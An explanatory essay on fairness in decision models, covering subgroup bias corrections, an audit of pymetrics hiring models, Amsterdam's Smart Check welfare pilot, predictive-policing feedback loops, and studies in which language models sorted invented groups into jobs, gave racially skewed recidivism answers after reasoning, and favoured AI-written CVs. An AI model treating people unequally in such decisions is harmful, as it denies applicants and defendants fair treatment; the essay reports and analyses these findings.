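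Reject option classification settles close cases in favour of the disadvantaged group. If the model favours men and white people, many of the close cases are non-white men and white women, who each have one advantage and one disadvantage. Correcting for sex then moves good outcomes from non-white men to white women, which widens the racial gap.

The same study found that when developers include both attributes from the start, three methods, one of them reweighting, reduced the largest gap between subgroups in at least 90% of cases. Reject option improved fairness in only 6.7% of cases. Across all 11 methods, correcting for two attributes instead of one increased the average loss of accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.4%. The loss on the F1 score, which combines the share of positives that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, rose from 0.8% to 1.7%.

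### Gains for one group and losses for another

Earlier studies of images and language found that corrections that narrowed a gap between groups did so mostly by levelling down. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, found a different pattern in tabular data, meaning records arranged in rows and columns like a lender's. They tested eight methods on 32 tasks, for 256 combinations. The advantaged group's selection rate fell significantly in 52.0% of them, and the disadvantaged group's rose significantly in 64.1%. Reweighting, for example, reduced the advantaged group's average selection rate from 48.9% to 44.6% and raised the other group's from 34.8% to 38.5%.

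Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, in which one group's gain is another's loss. The term is a little too strong, because the two changes often differed in size. One method took 2.6 points from the advantaged group and gave the disadvantaged group only 0.6, while another took 2.6 and gave 4.9. A higher selection rate also isn't always a benefit. False positive rates rose for the disadvantaged group in 60.9% of combinations, which in lending would mean more loans to people who can't repay them.

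They also tried applying one of the newest methods only to the disadvantaged group. This left the other group's results unchanged, preserved accuracy and raised the overall selection rate by only about one point compared with applying the method to everyone. A college with a fixed number of places could not do this because it means selecting more people. A lender with money to spare could, though it may count as disparate treatment.

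### A hiring tool that passed on average

All of these experiments used standard research datasets. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records from a system that employers used. The hiring company pymetrics had applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model then recommended some applicants, and employers usually rejected the rest.

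The company tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Researchers it paid for an earlier study confirmed that seven of its models were trained under a constraint on adverse impact. When the company analyzed all recommendations together, it found no gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule.

Bommasani and colleagues reached the same result when they pooled about 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so the researchers also examined the 1,746 positions separately, leaving out those with too few applicants who had reported their race. Among 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6% had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. Correcting for the number of positions tested reduced this to 10.6%,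 or 82 positions, which received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and they received 14.7% of applications.

If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains the contrast with the pooled result by imagining a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented figures and 100 applicants of each race for each job:

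| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 65% | 55% | 1.18 |
| Finance job | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 52.5% | 57.5% | 0.91 |

The real pattern was less symmetrical. Black applicants were somewhat less likely to be recommended overall, and the average hid positions where the gap was much wider. Only 0.5% of positions failed the test for white applicants, so large gaps in opposite directions did not simply cancel out.

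The study shows that the gaps existed but doesn't explain what caused them. The constraint may have held in pymetrics's tests and failed on applicants, which is plausible for models trained on as few as 50 employees. The applicants for some jobs may also have differed from the people in those tests. The models may have inherited gaps from employers' existing staff or reflected real differences in suitability. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, no evidence of how well the games predicted success at work and no access to the development process. They also couldn't compare the models with the same employers' earlier methods. The summary's statement that such tools "increase racial bias" therefore goes further than the evidence.

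About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, and the results may not apply to other kinds of screening, such as reading CVs. Even so, the effect of pooling matters for any regulator who audits a vendor. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of hiring tools, but the city's official example of the calculation appears to pool applications to different employers.

### What better testing costs

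Defenders of fairness constraints can reply that most of these failures come from poor testing. They can argue that developers should hold back some records for a final test, calculate a confidence interval for each gap (a range that probably contains the true value) and check subgroups as well as whole groups. This is a good reply to much of the evidence. Testing on new people exposed the failure in face recognition, and analysing each position separately exposed the gaps at pymetrics. Including both attributes prevented much of the harm caused by leaving one out.

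The main difficulty is the amount of data needed. Suppose one applicant in five is qualified, and a model selects about 80% of the qualified applicants. The table shows how many test records an employer needs for a 95% confidence interval on that rate in one subgroup.

| Subgroup's share of applicants | Records for a margin of ±10 points | Records for a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 2,500 |
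| 10% | 3,100 | 12,300 |
| 2% | 15,400 | 61,500 |

The employer can't also use these records for training, or the test will miss overfitting. It can't keep choosing between models on the same test records either, because it will eventually pick one that looks fair by luck. The lender at the start of this section, with only 50 repayers in group B, would have to measure a gap of about zero to be 95% confident that the true gap was below 10 points.

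Testing many subgroups produces more false alarms. If a model is fair to 20 subgroups and the developer runs an independent test on each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to suffer discrimination. Correcting for this makes real gaps harder to confirm. At pymetrics, the correction reduced the number of positions found to have adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, and some of the 54 removed may have had real gaps.

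Size-weighted measures take less data to check. Kearns and colleagues note that the data required grow in proportion to the number of attributes, not the number of subgroups. By a standard formula, about 18,000 records are enough to estimate, to within one percentage point, what share of all applicants belong to a given subgroup and get the job. About 53,000 are enough to do so for all 1,024 subgroups at once. But an error of one point is large for a subgroup that makes up only 2% of applicants.

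Testing a model on more records of the same kind can't show how it will treat a different population. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a randomly chosen test set shares the biases of the training data, and that the causes of those biases may not persist. It suggests also testing on pairs of people from different groups whose other features are similar. In a standard income dataset, such pairs made up only 19% of the test records, and the gap in true positive rates among them was 3 points. This check excludes people who have no close counterpart in the other group, so it could miss the people the model treats worst.

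## How a corrected welfare model in Amsterdam became biased in the other direction

In 2023 Amsterdam tested a welfare model on real applicants after correcting it for bias against people from migrant backgrounds. In the trial, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The case is unusually well documented because the city released its code and reports to Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. European privacy law stopped the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*).

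### The task and the training data

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in more of the cases it investigated, and reduce bias. It also projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

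Smart Check used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that calculates each feature's contribution separately, so staff could see what had raised an applicant's score. The model flagged everyone who scored above 0.56.

The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was partly a subjective judgement. Over half of the training records had a positive label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The training data came from people whom somebody already suspected, but the model would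 be used on everyone who applied.

### The city's measure of fairness

Amsterdam chose to equalise the "false positive share", which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The false positive rate divides the same number by only those who should not be flagged. The two are related as follows:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model. The last row follows from the formula.

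| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Investigation worthy (base rate) | 47% | 60% |

The gap between the groups is 4 percentage points on the city's measure and 18 on the false positive rate. It is smaller on the city's measure because fewer of the non-Dutch people were innocent, so there were fewer for the model to flag by mistake. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share on its measure to 13.7%, their false positive rate would have been 34%, and an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have been about a third more likely to face an investigation than an innocent Dutch one.

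The city chose this measure because it wanted to spread the harm of groundless investigations evenly. It rejected equalising the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, which it thought had more to do with efficiency. The city's measure is also easier to calculate, because staff need to check only the people the model flags, whereas the false positive rate requires knowing how many of the people it doesn't flag were innocent too.

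### The first model and the caseworkers

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few developers do. The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often, including the later results for the corrected model.

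| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch, apparently | Women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. This bias was new compared with the caseworkers' mistakes, but it looks more like an amplification of the difference already in the labels, because the 13-point gap in base rates in the earlier table became an 18-point gap in flags.

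The caseworkers' bias may have caused the model's opposite bias. Suppose that 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and caseworkers find 47 faulty applications in each group. They investigate 100 Dutch people but only 78 non-Dutch people, perhaps because they hesitate to accuse non-Dutch people without strong grounds. They therefore wrongly investigate 53 Dutch people and 31 non-Dutch people. But 47% of the investigated Dutch applications are faulty, compared with 60% of the non-Dutch ones. A model trained on the records of these investigations would learn to treat traits common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of risk. This explanation fits both sets of figures, but nobody has tested it.

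### The correction and its effect on parents

The city corrected the model by reweighting the training data, using the method described earlier. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose applications had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the rest. On the earlier applications, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost the same. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, because the city had not tried to correct any other gap.

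The correction widened the gap between groups in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is a stronger claim than the impossibility results support. It also found that reweighting harmed full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, by widening that difference. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

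Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials that reweighting might help people from migrant backgrounds overall but still leave the model unfair to migrant women.

### The 2023 pilot

The city was confident enough in the model to pilot it. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of government algorithms (the Algorithm Register), stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot ran from April to August 2023, although Lighthouse Reports dates the model's live use to June. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch legal article, reports that Smart Check assessed 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%).

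Staff checked each flagged application before deciding whether to pass it to an investigator. Based on their decisions, the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and applicants with children more often than those without.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives and apparently better performance than the old method. Çapkurt, vice-chair of a city privacy commission that had approved the project, also reports that the model selected cases more effectively. The accounts may rely on counts from different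 stages, since the staff's check removed some weak cases before an investigation began. The city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same applicants because the model had replaced the caseworkers during the pilot.

### Whether chance could explain the reversal

With only 408 flags, a gap between men and women could easily arise by chance. The table shows the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag a man or a woman. That probability depends on how many of the flags were wrong, and the calculation assumes that half of the 1,582 applicants were women.

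| Wrong flags in total | Women | Men | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 30% |
| 200 | 110 | 90 | 13% |
| 300 | 165 | 135 | 5% |

The gap between the sexes in the pilot is therefore weak evidence of bias. The change from the earlier test is larger than that gap, because the first model had wrongly flagged men more often. If both tests had produced 200 wrong flags among the same number of people, a change this large would still happen by chance about 8% of the time.

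If 70% of applicants were Dutch nationals and 200 flags were wrong, Dutch applicants would have to be about 35% more likely than others to be wrongly flagged before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. Lighthouse Reports describes the difference as substantial, and the bias had reversed for most of the groups it examined, which is evidence against chance. But those groups overlap heavily (nearly all Dutch citizens are also Western citizens, for instance), so they provide few independent tests.

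The bias in the first model is harder to attribute to chance. If its table covered 500 people in each group, chance would produce a gap this large in false positive share about 8% of the time, but a gap this large in false positive rates less than 0.01% of the time. The city's choice to measure false positive share had therefore also made a real bias harder to distinguish from noise.

### Other explanations

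The mix of applicants certainly changed between the training data and the pilot. Over half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, and far fewer would have been among ordinary applicants. This explains well why the model flagged so many people, but not why the bias reversed. Suppose the corrected model had false positive rates of 26% for Dutch people and 34% for non-Dutch people, which would have equalised their false positive shares (the proportion of everyone in each group who was wrongly flagged) in the earlier table. If only 7% of each group in the pilot were worth investigating, the shares would become 24% and 32%. Non-Dutch applicants would have been wrongly flagged more often, which is the opposite of what the city found.

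The applicants' traits may have changed as well. The earlier applications dated from the pandemic, when people who did not normally need welfare may have applied. Reweighting would then have corrected for a pattern that no longer existed. Suppose the uncorrected model scored non-Western applicants 10 points higher than Western ones in the old data, and the correction removed those 10 points. If the uncorrected model would have scored them only 4 points higher in 2023, the correction would leave them 6 points lower. But reweighting alone can't be the cause, because the corrected model showed no reversal on the earlier applications. This account also doesn't explain the change for men and women very well, since the weights did not depend on sex.

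Lighthouse Reports thinks a badly set threshold most likely explains the excess of flags, and notes that the city could easily have raised it. It finds the reversal harder to explain. A different threshold can change which group does worse, as the loan examples showed, but checking this would require individual scores, which the city could not release.

The people who decided whether a flag was wrong had also changed. In the earlier test, they were experts re-examining old files. In the pilot, according to Çapkurt, staff followed a checklist of six questions, which covered the applicant's income, assets and residence status, and whether the model's three most important data points clearly indicated a problem. A false positive here is a flag that the reviewer did not uphold. If reviewers were too ready to uphold flags against non-Dutch people, they would record too few false positives for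 them, which could partly explain why the model appeared biased against Dutch applicants. It might also be why the caseworkers' figures showed bias in the same direction.

The cause has not been established, and the totals the city released are unlikely to reveal it. A better test would run both versions of the model on the pilot's applicants and have reviewers judge a random sample of all the applications, without knowing the applicants' nationality or which ones the model had flagged. The figures are also in doubt, because when the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test records. Its results for the corrected model also differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding error, although they led to the same conclusions.

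### Objections and the decision to stop

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had opposed the project before these results existed. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It thought that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that using age was discriminatory. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The developers removed age and some other features but continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the government had wrongly accused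 tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

De Koning wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but he accepted that the city could not say "definitely" that the model didn't discriminate. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found it very hard to justify a model with an "enormous bias". The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

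Çapkurt objects that the alderman wanted bias ruled out with certainty, which nobody can ever do, and argues that the question should be how much bias is acceptable. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the journalists that stopping was also a decision to return to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always thought the old process discriminated.

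The city now plans to measure that bias. In a 2024 letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the alderman announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. These would also produce records of people nobody had suspected, which Smart Check's training data lacked.

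## Biases a system forms from its own decisions

Amsterdam's model learned only from people someone had already suspected, and many other systems learn only about the people they select. A lender must make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it, and an employer must hire someone to see how well they work. If either retrains its model on these results, its earlier decisions determine which records the model learns from.

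Mistakes against a group can then last much longer than mistakes in its favour. In an earlier example, a lender with 100 records of a small group had a 20% chance of wrongly refusing the whole group. Once it refuses the group, it gets no new records to reveal the mistake. If it had wrongly approved a group with many defaulters, the new loans would soon have exposed the error. If 20 small groups all repaid equally well, a lender like this would permanently exclude about four of them by chance.

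### Two districts with equal crime

Police can create the same problem by sending patrols to the places where they have found crime before. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as drawing balls from an urn. There are two districts, A and B, and one patrol. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the patrol to the matching district. The patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either district. If it finds one, the police add a ball of that district's colour.

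Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. If the patrol finds its first crime in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black one, so the patrol has a two-thirds chance of going to A the next day. Each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before, so A's share of patrols eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. In general, the final share is a random draw from a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start.

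| Records at the start (A and B) | Average final share of patrols for A | Chance that one district ends up with over 60% of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 and 10 | 50% | 37% |
| 100 and 100 | 50% | Less than 1% |

The crime rate affects how fast the records grow but not the final share. If A starts with 60 records and B with 40, A gets 60% of patrols on average, however long the process runs. The system tends to keep any gap it inherits, and chance can create a new gap if the system starts with few records. If the police tossed a coin each day to choose the district, both sets of records would grow at the same rate, and the police could see from them that crime was equal.

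When crime rates differ, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime, even if the chances of finding a crime are as close as 11% and 10%. But with 100 records for each district at the start, the police would typically have to record over three trillion incidents before the district with slightly more crime got 90% of the patrols. Discarding old records makes this much faster, because each new incident then counts for more, but a district can also lose its last record by chance and never get another patrol.

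Ensign and colleagues simulated areas of Oakland, California, using past police records and estimates of drug use from earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The table gives the share for the area with the most records when they paired it with each of two others. The last row follows from their formula for a system that keeps every record and gives equal weight to crimes that patrols find and crimes that residents report.

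| | Paired with the area with the second most records | Paired with a randomly chosen area |
|---|---|---|
| Share of estimated drug use | 57% | 61% |
| Share of past records | 62% | 99% |
| Final share of patrols, using only crimes that patrols find | 100% | 100% |
| Final share of patrols, also using residents' reports | 60% | 66% |

In the first pair, the system amplified a small gap in the records until one area got every patrol, while in the second, nearly all of the gap was there from the start. Residents' reports reduce the error to between three and five points because people can report crimes where there is no patrol. But this assumes that residents of every area report crime at the same rate, which Ensign and colleagues consider doubtful.

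### Correcting the records

One way to correct crime records for uneven patrols between two districts is to discard a larger share of the incidents from the district that gets more patrols. When a patrol finds a crime, the police add it to the records with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose district A gets 90% of patrols and district B gets 10%, and patrols find a crime 20% of the time in both. Patrols that find a crime in A make up 18% of all patrols, and the police record a tenth of those crimes. Patrols that find one in B make up 2%, and the police record nine tenths of those. Each district therefore adds a recorded crime from 1.8% of all patrols, which matches their equal crime rates.

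| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 180 | 20 |
| Share of crimes added to the records | 10% | 90% |
| Records added | 18 | 18 |

The numbers of new records are now equal, like the crime rates, so A's share of patrols will fall towards 50%. If the crime rates differed, the numbers of new records would differ in the same proportion. The police could also keep every record but give less weight to those made where patrols are more frequent, which is a standard way to analyse surveys that reach some people more often than others.

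The correction requires no change to the prediction program. Ensign and colleagues tested it with PredPol, a program then used by police in Los Angeles, which assumes that a crime makes further crimes nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake causes aftershocks. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times, retraining the program each day on the previous 180 days. Patrol shares varied wildly between runs without the correction. The corrected shares were still very noisy, but they fluctuated around the right proportion.

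Weighting cannot correct the data for a district that police never patrol. The method also assumes that officers record crime equally readily everywhere. If they arrest people for minor offences in one district and ignore the same offences in another, the corrected system will treat the difference in arrests as a real difference in crime. A lender can get repayment records for the kind of people it refuses only by approving some of them at random and accepting the losses. Amsterdam's planned random checks serve the same purpose.

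### Forty hiring decisions

A language model can form a similar bias within a single conversation, without retraining. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The model advises the mayor of an invented city on 40 vacancies. For each one, it chooses between four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It is given no other information about them. After each choice, it is told whether the applicant was a good fit, and it earns a point if so. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model is not told this.

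The jobs fall into four classes, according to whether people associate them with competence and with warmth. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers only on competence, childcare aides only on warmth, and janitors on neither. The stratification index measures how far each group ends up in particular classes:

index = 2 − average of H, where H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of a group's jobs in each class, and H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the jobs are spread. H is 2 when a group has a quarter of its jobs in each class and 0 when all its jobs are in one class, so the index runs from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete separation. Wu and colleagues ran the game 30 times for each model and style of prompt. The last column below gives an invented spread that would produce each index value if every group had that spread.

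| Who chose | Index | Spread of a group's jobs across the four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% |
| People | 0.84 | 70%, 20%, 10%, 0% |
| Main models, on average | 1.39 | 85%, 15%, 0%, 0% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | 97.5%, 2.5%, 0%, 0% |

Random assignment scores above 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, and chance rarely spreads ten jobs evenly. All the main models scored higher than people. Newer and larger models generally scored higher than their predecessors. When both answered without reasoning first, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79, more than eight times the older Claude 3 Haiku's score.

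The models must have formed most of these preferences during the game, because the same group could get different jobs in different runs. The Tufa, for example, might become doctors in one run and janitors in the next. If the preferences had come from the training data, each group should have got the same jobs every time. Wu and colleagues compared each group's jobs between runs on a scale from 0 (the same spread in every run) to 1 (no overlap). The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47.

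Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. It scored only 0.30 when it answered without reasoning, so its choices were more consistent between runs. Wu and colleagues also tested for existing associations by asking models to fill single vacancies, with no earlier results to learn from. Over 400 such choices, Claude's index was 0.234. With 400 choices divided evenly between the groups, chance alone would give about 0.02. Wu and colleagues describe Claude's index as well below the random value, but 0.25 is the random value for 40 choices. Claude may therefore have started with some association between names and jobs, unless it chose some groups so rarely that chance distorted the figure.

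The tendency to sort invented groups into different jobs may come from training, even where the pairings themselves are new. Human writing contains many generalisations about which groups suit which work, and models may have learned to look for such differences. The instructions also stated that jobs may require different kinds of skills. However, the training data could not explain why a model makes the Tufa doctors in one run and janitors in another.

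### Whether the models made a mistake

Wu and colleagues attribute the sorting to too little exploration, with the models repeating early successes instead of trying other groups. In this game, though, exploring doesn't raise the average score, because every strategy, including hiring a Tufa for every job, averages 36 points out of 40. The model lacks this information, but repeating a choice that has just worked is still reasonable. The mayor therefore loses nothing from the sorting, while a Weki who wants to be a doctor may never get the chance. An employer who checks only whether its hires succeed would also have no reason to notice the sorting.

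A simple rule could produce much of the pattern, even if the model doesn't rate one group above another. Suppose a model hires from the same group again after a success in a class of job, and switches groups after a failure. It would repeat its choice nine times out of ten when the success rate is 90%, but only one time in ten when the rate is 10%.

When Wu and colleagues reduced the success rate to 10%, the sorting weakened. GPT-4o's index fell below the random value without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's did with reasoning. But Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 without reasoning, compared with 0.31 with it. The simple rule can't explain why Llama 4 Maverick kept sorting groups into particular jobs when nine out of ten hires failed. In another version, each job had a different success rate, between 6% and 87%, based on GPT-4o's estimates of how many people could do it. GPT-4o scored 0.82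 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

Asking a model to reason first usually reduced the index only slightly, and increasing the randomness of its answers made no significant difference for three of the four models tested. Giving the models more information about applicants reduced the index more. In a similar game about finding homes for refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced the index for ethnic groups by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. But the models may have begun to sort people by age or education instead, which an index for ethnic groups would not detect.

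Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, sometimes helped. The only instruction that worked for nearly all of them was a bonus for variety:

bonus = 1/(1 + number of people from that group already hired for that class of job)

If each class of job comes up ten times, always hiring the same group for a class earns about 12 bonus points over the game, while rotating between the groups earns about 27. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash spread the groups more evenly than random assignment did. The models were following a new goal that rewarded rotation, so the result doesn't show that they had stopped drawing conclusions about groups. The bonus also reduced the number of successful hires when Wu and colleagues secretly made each group better at one class of job.

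The game shows that a model with a memory of its decisions can start treating equal groups differently, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in hiring. Real employers see qualifications and experience, wait months to learn how a new employee performs, and rarely have a 90% success rate. The game's measures also cover which jobs each group got, not what the models inferred about the groups. If many employers used such systems separately, each system might come to favour a different group, and the average gap across all employers could be close to zero.

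### Reasoning that changes some answers

Language models that reason before they answer can also treat individuals unequally without much effect on averages. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) gave three open models descriptions of people and asked whether each person earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would miss a credit card payment. They paired each description with another that differed only in sex or race. The models answered once with their usual reasoning and once without it.

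| Answers to the two descriptions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same with and without reasoning | 37,208 |
| Different only without reasoning (resolved) | 620 |
| Different only with reasoning (created) | 3,508 |
| Different both times | 68 |

Reasoning raised the share of pairs in which only one person got a "yes" from 1.7% to 8.6%, creating almost six times as many of these unequal pairs as it resolved. Yet the gap between groups in the share of "yes" answers rose in four of the nine combinations of model and task, fell in four and stayed the same in one. No gap changed by more than 3.5 percentage points, because the new differences went both ways. Only the man or white person got a "yes" in 1,638 of the new unequal pairs, and only the woman or non-white person did in 1,870.

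The ratio of created to resolved differences makes reasoning look worse than it was. Without reasoning, the models gave the same answer to both items in over 98% of pairs, so there were few differences to resolve. Reasoning resolved 90% of those and created a difference in 8.6% of the pairs that had matching answers. Pan and colleagues calculate that the ratio would have been higher if reasoning had changed each answer independently.

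Some of the earlier agreement also had little value. Without reasoning, the model QwQ-32B predicted that almost none of the defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend, which treats everyone alike but is useless as a prediction. With reasoning, it answered "yes" about half the time, so its answers could differ far more.

Many of the new differences may reflect general instability rather than sex or race. Reasoning involves many steps, and a small difference in the description can change its course. Pan and colleagues turned off random sampling, so the same description should always produce the same answer, but they did not test how often an irrelevant change, such as a different hobby, would alter that answer. Differences caused by such changes would be new but would not consistently favour one group.

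The COMPAS results for QwQ-32B are harder to explain this way. Among its created pairs, the model predicted that only the non-white person would reoffend in 269 cases and that only the white person would in 82. This imbalance probably comes from the training data, since the internet contains a lot of text that associates race with crime. The model's tendency to answer "no" may have hidden this association until reasoning brought it into the answers.

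### Imitating biases that researchers describe

A model can also adopt a bias from a text that warns against it. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested two models for loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, and not for bias between groups. The models decided whether to accept bets on a coin toss, such as winning $6 or losing $5. With no research to read, GPT-4o gave losses 1.09 times the weight of gains. It gave them 1.79 times the weight after reading the summary of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 times with a paper that found almost none.

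The models also copied people regardless of how good the evidence was. An invented experiment with 43 participants influenced them about as much as one with 10,583. In another test, the researchers told the models that people preferred 12 units of one currency to 11 units of an equally valuable one. This shows only that people like having more money, but the models then favoured the first currency.

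Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about bias could become self-fulfilling prophecies. Their test of real papers is weak evidence for this, because they told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model that gave losses more weight may just have been following instructions. The experiments also placed the research in the prompt, so they don't show the effect of training a model on the same paper among billions of other documents. If training does have this effect, the bias would come from accurate descriptions of other people's errors in the training data, which a search for prejudiced text could miss.

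### A preference for text written by models

Laurito and colleagues found in 2025 that language models tend to favour text written by language models. The New York Post (2026) described similar research on hiring. The researchers called the preference "a novel form of bias" and found it was strongest in accounting, sales and finance.

A screening model that favours CVs written by AI could disadvantage a group even if group membership itself had no effect on its decisions. Suppose the model passes 50% of applicants whose CVs were written by AI and 30% of equally good applicants who wrote their own. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B use AI, the model passes 42% of group A and 38% of group B. This gap would not appear in hiring records from before applicants had such tools.

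The preference for machine-written CVs may still come from training. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. These ratings reward a certain polished style, which a model may then favour in other texts. Text that resembles the model's own may also be easier for it to predict. Or the machine-written CVs may be better, in which case preferring them is not obviously a bias. Researchers can test whether they are better by keeping the facts in each CV the same and comparing the model's choices with those of experienced recruiters.

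### CVs that models write and screen

In November 2026 the journal PNAS published *Automating inequality?*, a study of models that write CVs and models that judge them. Under the plan, which Elass (2024) registered in advance in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan would tell a model that a job seeker was a woman or a man, or would not mention gender. Six models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). After the researchers removed direct references to gender, another program could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time. The writing models had therefore added proxies for gender that a screening model could use.

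The average gap between men's and women's screening scores across all occupations was close to zero. But the models tended to score women lower in occupations with few women, and men lower in occupations with few men. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, gives the sizes of these gaps in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). In the most segregated occupations, scores differed by about 2.7%. Where fewer than 10% of workers were women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower.

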